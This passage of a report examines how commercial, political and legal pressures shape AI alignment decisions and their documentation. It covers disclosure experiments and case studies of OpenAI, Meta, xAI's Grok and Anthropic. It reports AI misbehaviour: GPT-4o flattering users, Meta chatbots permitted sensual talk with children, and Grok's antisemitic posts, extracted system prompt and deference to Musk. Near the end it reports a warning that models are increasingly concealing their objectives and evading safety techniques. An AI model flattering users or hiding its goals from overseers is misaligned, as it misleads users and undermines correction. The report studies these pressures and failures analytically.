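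Readers' opinions of a label are weaker evidence than a change in their behavior. The trial described in *What's documented in AI?* measured downloads, so it could not show whether the added model cards helped anyone choose a more suitable model.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about flattery by chatbots in a much larger experiment. Participants were asked to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. The researchers published their plan beforehand and analysed results from 2,610 people. One group saw no label, another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships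 and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, by at most 0.18 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that, if trust scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a random person who saw no label about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. None of the labels reliably changed how much people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

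The experiment does not rule out a small benefit. For both warnings, the 95% intervals included a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, and Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that effects of 0.15 or more would matter. They also tested only one conversation per person, with an older model they had made unusually flattering. Still, participants could see the warning throughout the conversation. The same sentence deep inside a long system card would probably influence fewer users.

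### When disclosure makes advice worse

No common template has a field for the pressures behind an alignment decision, so the closest experimental evidence on disclosing them comes from research on conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can hurt the people the disclosure is meant to protect.

Their first experiment involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to estimators, who saw it for only about ten seconds from about a metre away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested $20.16 on average when estimators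 did not know about it, and $24.16 when they did.

But the students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that avoided this problem. In this one, 261 people estimated or advised on the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Only advisers could see tax valuations and the prices of similar houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Where the researchers required disclosure, advisers wrote out by hand that they earned more if the estimate was high.

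| Average per house | Adviser gains from accuracy, undisclosed | Adviser gains from a high estimate, undisclosed | Adviser gains from a high estimate, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's guess | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.86 | $2.67 | $2.98 |

Estimators became more sceptical when they learned of the conflict, and the average amount they subtracted from the advice rose from about $11,000 to about $26,000. But advisers had raised their suggestions by about $19,000, which more than offset the larger deduction. Estimators earned over a third less with disclosure than without it. The apparent rise in advisers' pay could have been due to chance.

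Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount the advice, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. According to an entry of the same title in FORRT's database of replications, Sah (2019) successfully replicated the study but, like the original researchers, found little or no effect on the people receiving advice.

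By contrast, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts* found deceptive advice and mistrust equally common with and without disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge the disagreement but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Lab Manager's *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* describes a field experiment with a journal's peer reviewers. Most of them strongly believed that they could correct for a disclosed conflict, although Leslie John, one of the researchers, pointed out that nobody had told them how.

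A reader of AI documentation would face the same difficulty. Suppose the company in the medicine-dose example wrote in its system card that its largest customer had complained about refusals. A hospital considering the chatbot would have reason to distrust the reported figure of 4 unsafe answers out of 50, but would not know whether the true figure was 4 or 10. The company might also feel freer to present its results favourably after disclosing the complaint.

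Unlike the hospital, a regulator that can demand the test records does not have to guess how much to discount the figure. Cain also expects disclosure to help people who know how to adjust for a conflict, such as experienced managers in government agencies. The participants in these experiments were playing for a few dollars, and no adviser risked a fine. The results therefore give a stronger reason to send a disclosure of pressure to someone who can investigate it than to keep it out of public documents.

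### How vendors fill in a FactSheet

Sellers of AI systems write documentation partly to win customers. The GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments formed in 2023, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data, performance and governance. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, interviewed nine people from vendors, including chief executives and a marketing lead, and ten public employees, including procurement and privacy specialists. They also scored the 39 FactSheets vendors had submitted by October 2025, giving one to three points for each of four subjects.

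Vendors were best at describing what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets received the top score for describing intended use and its limits, while 22 received the lowest score for describing training data. One vendor wrote only that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not easily repeat a test or compare two products.

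Many answers read like advertising. One vendor promised to "revolutionize government operations". Another answered the question about performance by citing a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which does not show whether the reports were correct.

In interviews with Kuehnert and colleagues, vendors were open about the commercial reasons for such answers. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Competitors can read the registry too, and another vendor would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Some vendors also worried that rivals could use public records laws to obtain whatever they told an agency.

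Vendors sometimes don't have the information, because many build their products on a large developer's model and cannot find out what data the developer used. If a company had built a hospital helpline on the chatbot in the medicine example, it might notice that the chatbot had started to state doses, but it could not tell the hospital why.

### What public buyers do with it

Public employees wanted different things from the FactSheet. A finance specialist in a small city did not care how a system worked and asked, "how does it solve the problem?" An AI programme manager in a larger city was always thinking about training data, because of the risks to women and people of colour. Agencies often lack staff who can interpret technical answers, so they rely on certificates for general security and management practices. Those certificates do not show whether a model is biased or suits the agency's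 purpose. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked whether a FactSheet was complete, so a vendor could pass by answering every question vaguely.

The FactSheet was more useful for starting a conversation with vendors. One vendor wrote that its results "totally depend on the use case", which gives an agency a reason to describe its own use and ask for evidence about that use. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship with us" and did not expect a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products on the FactSheet alone and suggest that governments combine it with independent audits and trials.

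They also draw on Bovens's account of accountability, with the vendor as the actor and the purchasing government as part of the forum. The government can question the vendor and refuse to buy, which gives it more power than most people who read a model card online. But the government and the public may want different things. If a city wants a chatbot that answers residents' questions to refuse less often, the city itself puts pressure on the vendor and has little reason to ask the vendor to publish the request.

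The vendors in the study had already chosen to take part in a disclosure programme, so companies that avoid such programmes may well disclose less. None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees. A large developer with its own lawyers might write a more complete document, or a more cautious one. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition and worked with its leaders. This gave them access to vendors who rarely talk to academics, but it may also have attracted people who already supported the coalition's aims.

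### Who decides what goes into the record

Data workers often have little say over the categories they apply. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) report that companies that process data for others generally follow the categories their clients give them, and that workers tend to trust their managers when unsure or in disagreement. The researchers want documentation to make these relationships explicit because such relationships affect the datasets used to train commercial products.

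Winecoff and Bogen summarise an ethnographic study in which business demands largely determined how an organisation documented its data. Staff who thought about their labels recognised that identity is complex, but the organisation still sorted people into racial categories that could not overlap. A completed datasheet could list those categories accurately without mentioning the staff's doubts.

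This research mainly concerned images, but companies also give instructions to the annotators who judge chatbots' answers. In the medicine example, an annotator might think an answer should ask the user's age before stating a dose. If the client's guidelines reward short answers, the annotator may mark a shorter answer that doesn't ask as better. The dataset would then record a preference the annotator did not hold.

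Engineers and product teams have their own reasons to leave information out of documentation. In their review of 21 empirical studies from 2024 or earlier, Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners often see documentation as less relevant to promotion than product work. The people who write documentation may also not benefit from it. When short of time, some practitioners copied text from documents about other systems or left questions blank rather than look for the answers.

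Staff may also notice an ethical problem and decide not to write it down. Winecoff and Bogen found that some staff felt unqualified to predict how others would use a system, while others feared that a list of concerns would give readers a false sense of security. Some may also want to avoid personal responsibility. Winecoff and Bogen suggest, without direct evidence, that staff may also worry about lawsuits or bad publicity if outsiders obtain the document. If so, laws that force companies to publish more documentation could make staff less willing to record problems.

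The form of an objection may also matter. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) studied people who do ethics work on AI. Some tried to gain authority for this work by presenting it as objective and quantitative. Others spoke from their own experience and found that colleagues did not treat their views as legitimate. A model card suits the first approach because most of its evidence is test results. A safety manager whose objection to the new dosing rule came from years of working with suicidal patients would have less to put in a results table than a colleague who could cite a refusal rate.

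Research inside the leading AI companies could show whether these older findings still apply. METR's 2026 interviews at Anthropic were about the speed of research, not how staff write system cards.

### From noticing a problem to acting on it

Boyd's encouraging results on documentation and the discouraging results of the workplace studies concern different stages of the same process. A datasheet may help an engineer notice a problem, but the engineer then has to decide whether to report it, and a manager has to decide whether to change the product.

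A rough calculation shows how much the later stages matter. Taken at face value, Boyd's figures imply that 33 out of 100 engineers would notice an ethical problem without a datasheet and 64 would notice it with one. If a company acted on only one in ten of the problems its engineers noticed, the datasheet would increase the number of engineers whose concern led to a change from about 3 to about 6. If the company acted on half, the number would be about 16 even without a datasheet, and 32 with one.

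Boyd therefore recommends changes beyond the document, such as including ethical problems in job descriptions and rewarding engineers who raise them. Even just asking about such problems may help, since every participant without a datasheet had raised at least one issue by the end of the interview. Boyd suggests that companies ask at irregular intervals, because staff who are asked at every meeting may get used to saying "no".

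Documentation may have some influence on a reluctant manager. If an engineer records in a datasheet that a face-recognition system may fail on darker skin, the company cannot easily claim later that nobody knew. This gives the manager a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to keep the warning out of the datasheet. Which reason is stronger probably depends on whether anyone outside the company can demand the datasheet and penalise false statements in it.

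### What interviews cannot show

Interviews have given researchers direct accounts of commercial pressure, which completed templates rarely contain, but researchers cannot tell from them how common such pressure is. The nine vendors were not a random sample, and one more or one fewer who worried about competitors would change the share by 11 percentage points. People also describe their motives selectively, and an engineer may not know that a rule changed because of a customer's conversation with an executive.

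Confidentiality also makes accountability harder. Kuehnert and colleagues altered job titles and removed participants' identifiers from some sensitive quotations. This protected participants and probably made them more candid, but it also prevents readers from checking a story against e-mails or asking the company to respond. If a product manager told researchers that a customer's complaint had led to a looser refusal rule, the researchers would probably have to publish the story without naming the customer, the company or the model.

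## Alignment decisions whose causes became public by other routes

In a few cases from 2025 and 2026, the public learned which company and model were involved, and much of the reason for the decision, because a product failed, someone leaked a document or a dispute went to court. OpenAI and Anthropic also named a pressure on their decisions in their published policies.

### OpenAI's flattering update

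On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's public documents gave little warning of the problem. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so readers knew that the company wanted to avoid it but not that training was encouraging it. OpenAI publishes system cards for major launches, but it considered this update subtle. It did not announce the update in advance and later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

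OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and the software developer Simon Willison called it thin. Willison (2025) much preferred the second, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals, or ways of scoring answers, in training, and that the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

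An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' votes give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and the votes for 10%, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, although nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

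OpenAI could still have caught the problem before release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company considered holding the update back on their judgement alone but launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it now calls wrong.

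Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. In its post-mortem, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests, but did not mention that HH had raised the return rate.

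The two accounts don't quite match on the warnings either. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI also described the version it restored as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates, which included the restored one, had been too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

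In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it does not aim to hold users' attention, but that it does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. However, return rates don't distinguish people who come back for good advice from people who come back for praise.

OpenAI has acknowledged the new reward signal, the testers' doubts and the reliance on user approval. The higher return rate was reported by employees, and nobody has shown that an executive approved HH to raise it. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen", and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. These statements are good evidence of the pressure on later decisions, but they came six months after the decision on HH and so cannot explain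 it. By November, OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, whose claims about ChatGPT's conduct remained allegations.

Some of the pressure came from users. When OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt by users who found its successor cold. Only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that could have been 100,000 people.

Outsiders therefore know what OpenAI decided, most of the evidence it used and one alternative it rejected, but they know less about who made the decision. Turley oversaw the update, but the post-mortem attributes the final decision to "we".

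### Meta's chatbot standards

Meta permitted its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The permission appeared in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what behavior staff and contractors should accept when they built and trained the chatbots. Reuters obtained a copy and reported on it in August 2025, in an article that Global News reprinted as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

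Meta had published nothing comparable. The 2025 transparency index found that the company did not even list the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 4. The leaked standards contained many such restrictions, including a ban on chatbots giving definitive medical advice in words such as "I recommend". Willison (2025) understood why Meta kept the document confidential, but thought such documents were among the best guides to how these systems would behave.

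Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. The company removed the passages after Reuters asked questions, but declined to release the revised standards. Senator Markey's office pointed out that Meta had used the guidelines internally and changed them only after reporters asked about them.

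According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. Most system cards give less information about who made a decision, and these approvals make the word "erroneous" hard to accept without further explanation. But the leak did not show who had proposed the passages or why. Senator Josh Hawley tried to find out in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), which demanded every draft and asked who approved the policies and how long they had been in effect.

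Some answers came from a lawsuit New Mexico filed against Meta in 2023. The state obtained internal messages through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages, which became public in January 2026. In early 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic companions that were under 18, and its global safety head agreed.

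According to a meeting summary from 20 February 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted to present the policy in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship" and to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could switch the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a "Mark decision".

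The state alleges that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's advice. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking. None of the messages in the filing came from Zuckerberg, and one employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance. The safety staff seem to have agreed with him on the second point. The messages support the claim that he rejected parental controls, but they do not show how the standards came to permit "sensual" conversations with children.

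The messages Reuters quoted also contain no revenue target or forecast of user numbers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried in an e-mail that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and predicted a public backlash. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, later said that Meta had chosen profit over child safety. That may be right, but the pressure documented in the messages is the chief executive's preference for fewer restrictions.

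The case ended in a judgment that Meta says it will appeal. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge rejected Meta's "exasperated surprise" that young people had not used its chatbots as instructed. He ordered the company to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with the chatbots. KSL NewsRadio's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (2026) reports that Meta must also pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. Most of the case concerned Facebook and Instagram, and in his few paragraphs on chatbots the judge did not say who at Meta had approved the standards.

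The court was a forum in Bovens's full sense, and through it the state learned that Meta had rejected parental controls, a fact Meta had no reason to publish. But even this forum ruled on the harm rather than the reasons for the decision.

### Grok's changing instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

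In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation and evaded the company's review process. It promised tighter checks and began publishing the system prompts on GitHub.

That gave outsiders a much better view of the next change. In early July, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The company deleted the line and apologised a few days later. It blamed an update to code elsewhere in the system, which for 16 hours had given Grok outdated instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

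Published prompts are useful because anyone can read the exact wording, see when it changed and test its effect. Model cards rarely allow such a direct check on a single decision. In September 2025, for example, The New York Times put the same political questions to Grok under different versions of its prompt and found that the July changes had moved many answers to the right.

A published prompt covers only one influence on a chatbot's behaviour. xAI said that much of the trouble on 8 July came from instructions elsewhere in its code. That month, users also noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering a question on a controversial subject, although its prompt did not instruct it to. xAI explained that the model had inferred that it should match its maker's views, and changed the prompt to discourage this.

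The published prompts revealed least about any pressure behind the changes. In June, Musk publicly complained that Grok was repeating the mainstream media and said he was working on it. The July line followed within weeks. The two are probably related, but outsiders have only the order of events to go on, and the published prompt does not show who asked for the line or why. The federal order on ideological neutrality cannot be the cause, because Trump signed it later in July. For the May change, xAI did not name the employee or explain the motive. Of the five questions, the company answered only the first well.

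### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Here the developer mostly refused to change, which is partly why the pressure became public. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

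These bans are a borderline example of an alignment decision because they were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Readers could not have learned about them from Claude's constitution, which covers only the models Anthropic offers for general use. The Pentagon used a separate version, Claude Gov, under a looser usage policy that permitted offensive cyber operations, among other things.

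The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an unusually full account because the government had to file its records. These include drafts of the contract and e-mails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an under secretary from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

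At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a wartime production law to compel it to serve the military without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

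Nobody disputes the demand or the deadline, but the government and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the punishment. The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic because the company might interfere with its models during military operations. Anthropic said the government was retaliating for its views. Two courts have reached different conclusions.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that Anthropic could not access or alter a model once the military had installed it, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Anthropic told Axios that it was pleased and wanted to keep working with the government (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

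A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it up.

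Refusing may also have been good for business. In an April order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court cited Amodei's remark to employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the App Store. This happened after the refusal, so it doesn't show that Anthropic refused in order to win customers. The company also faced serious losses and later had to explain the dispute to investors.

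The litigation partly answered all five questions. Outsiders know what Anthropic kept and who led the negotiations (Amodei), and they know several of the alternatives and the details of the pressure. The answer about evidence is the weakest, because Amodei wrote that the limits reflected Claude's training and testing, but the court's account includes no test results that would let a reader judge whether Claude was too unreliable.

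The records also revealed a smaller case from 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's purposes. The case resembles the customer's complaint in the medicine-dose example, and Anthropic's response was probably fine, since a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. It drew attention only because the government's lawyers later used it against Anthropic.

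### Safety frameworks that cite competitors

The last case, OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, became public without a leak or lawsuit. The new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

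The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause training if the company's models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The third version, released in February 2026, drops the unconditional promise and separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

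In both cases, the public learned of the pressure because the developer published it. Anthropic also explained why it had decided against keeping its old promise. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn, and Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports, some of which METR later reviewed.

The stated reasons may not be the whole explanation. Neither company identified the rival it had in mind or described any internal objections. Blaming reckless competitors also makes a company look better than saying that a pause would cost it revenue, although either reason would usually lead to the same policy. Anthropic released its new policy on the day Hegseth set his deadline, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection, because a policy of that length takes more than a day to write and the Pentagon's demands concerned different restrictions.

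These revisions show that companies sometimes name the pressure behind a decision in published documents. Together with OpenAI's post-mortem, they also show that companies sometimes explain themselves without a court order. The pressures they disclosed, such as rivals' conduct or users' approval, come from outside the company and affect the whole industry. No company wrote in these documents that an executive, an investor or a particular customer had asked for a weaker safeguard. Information about that kind of pressure comes from employees, internal messages and court records.

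### The cases nobody hears about

Each of these routes has its own bias. In a post-mortem, the company chooses what to admit. An authentic leaked document may still lack the e-mails that would explain it. Lawyers quote the messages that help their side, although their opponents can answer and a judge can see more of the record. The evidence in the OpenAI case is relatively strong because the company and its employees independently described the same conflict between user approval and testers' doubts. On Grok, outsiders have little besides the prompts and the company's statements.

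A more serious problem is that these cases are not a representative sample. GPT-4o and Grok became news because they failed conspicuously, and Meta because somebody leaked its standards. Anthropic's dispute became public in large part because the company resisted. If a company quietly gives a powerful customer what it wants, the product may work well, and there would be no customer complaint or lawsuit to make the decision public.

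Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" the same concerns. Those vendors may have had no objections, negotiated limits in private, or changed their models or policies under pressure; his remark doesn't show which. Whatever they agreed to left much less of a public record than Anthropic's refusal did.

Invented numbers show how far such a record can mislead. Suppose governments and large customers make 200 demands for changes to AI models.

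| Invented example | Company complies | Company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 180 | 20 |
| Share that becomes public | 1 in 60 | 3 in 5 |
| Cases the public knows about | 3 | 12 |

Companies refused only 10% of all the demands, but 80% of the known ones (12 of 15). A reader who relied on news reports and court records would conclude that developers usually refuse.

The same selection effect probably makes pressure look more harmful than it is. If customers complain about needless refusals and a developer fixes them sensibly, as Anthropic seems to have done for the CDC, reporters have no story. The five cases show that outside demands, owners' preferences and competition can affect alignment decisions, but not how often this happens or how often the result is bad.

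The causes may come out late, if they do at all. OpenAI published its post-mortem a week after the release, but the employees' account of return rates took seven months to come out. The summary of Zuckerberg's February 2024 meeting became public almost two years after the meeting, and Meta's chatbots had been talking to teenagers for most of that time.

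## What Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed

A company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers what could hurt its business, including pressures it would have little reason to mention in a system card. Anthropic filed its registration statement with the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

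Anthropic had also published a risk report in August and system cards in September and November, so outsiders can compare what it told investors with what it told people interested in safety.

### Material facts and liability

Before companies first sell stock to the public, they file a registration statement on Form S-1 that describes their business, finances, ownership and risks. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC for review in June. The SEC's staff check whether a company has followed the disclosure rules and can ask for changes, but they do not vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", the part of the document meant for buyers.

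Much of what a company must disclose depends on materiality, the principle that Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to follow when they report on AI. Under US law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy shares. A new rule on medicine doses would not be material unless it could noticeably affect sales or lead to costly lawsuits.

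Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact they needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company lied on purpose. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. The cover page of Anthropic's filing listed 22 such banks, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

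In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company and some existing shareholders offered 825 million shares. If a false statement cost buyers $20 a share, they could claim up to $16.5 billion, whereas the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

### Rivals and computing bills

Anthropic describes competition more bluntly to investors than it does in Claude's constitution. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core plan as using AI to speed up its AI development, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to pursue the same acceleration that it treats as a warning sign in its safety framework. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not unilaterally slow down the most advanced development, a conclusion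 consistent with the February revision of the framework.

The computing bills add to this pressure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the October filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A week later, the first amendment to the filing showed a total of about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Rijo reports that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, mainly because it had rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice.

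A company with bills of that size has a strong reason to avoid anything that slows sales, such as a delayed release or a model that refuses too often. But Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale and took in more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year, so the pressure is not an emergency.

### Who can outvote whom

The filing is much more informative than any system card about who holds power at Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If most of the founders cannot agree, this share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.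 Anthropic tells buyers that until then they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

Another single share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and use the share to elect a majority of the board. In October, the trust had four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and one vacant seat. Since April, Anthropic has also let the trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support, and doubts that the trustees amount to an AI safety body.

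Under these arrangements, public shareholders could not vote out managers who kept a strict refusal rule. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but both also sell Anthropic computing power and could press it as suppliers. Outsiders can work out from the filing who would win a formal vote, but few alignment decisions are put to a vote.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance several interests. The cover of its filing lists these as the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not specify how much weight each gets. The board could loosen a refusal rule because patients need answers or because customers are leaving, and defend either decision as a fair balance. Under Delaware law, which governs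 the company, only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a patient could not.

### Government retaliation and harder testing

Anthropic connects pressure to a particular decision most clearly when discussing its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It tells investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protection, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Court records already showed what the government had demanded, and the filing adds how the company thinks its refusal could lose it business unrelated to defence.

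Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It adds that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment.

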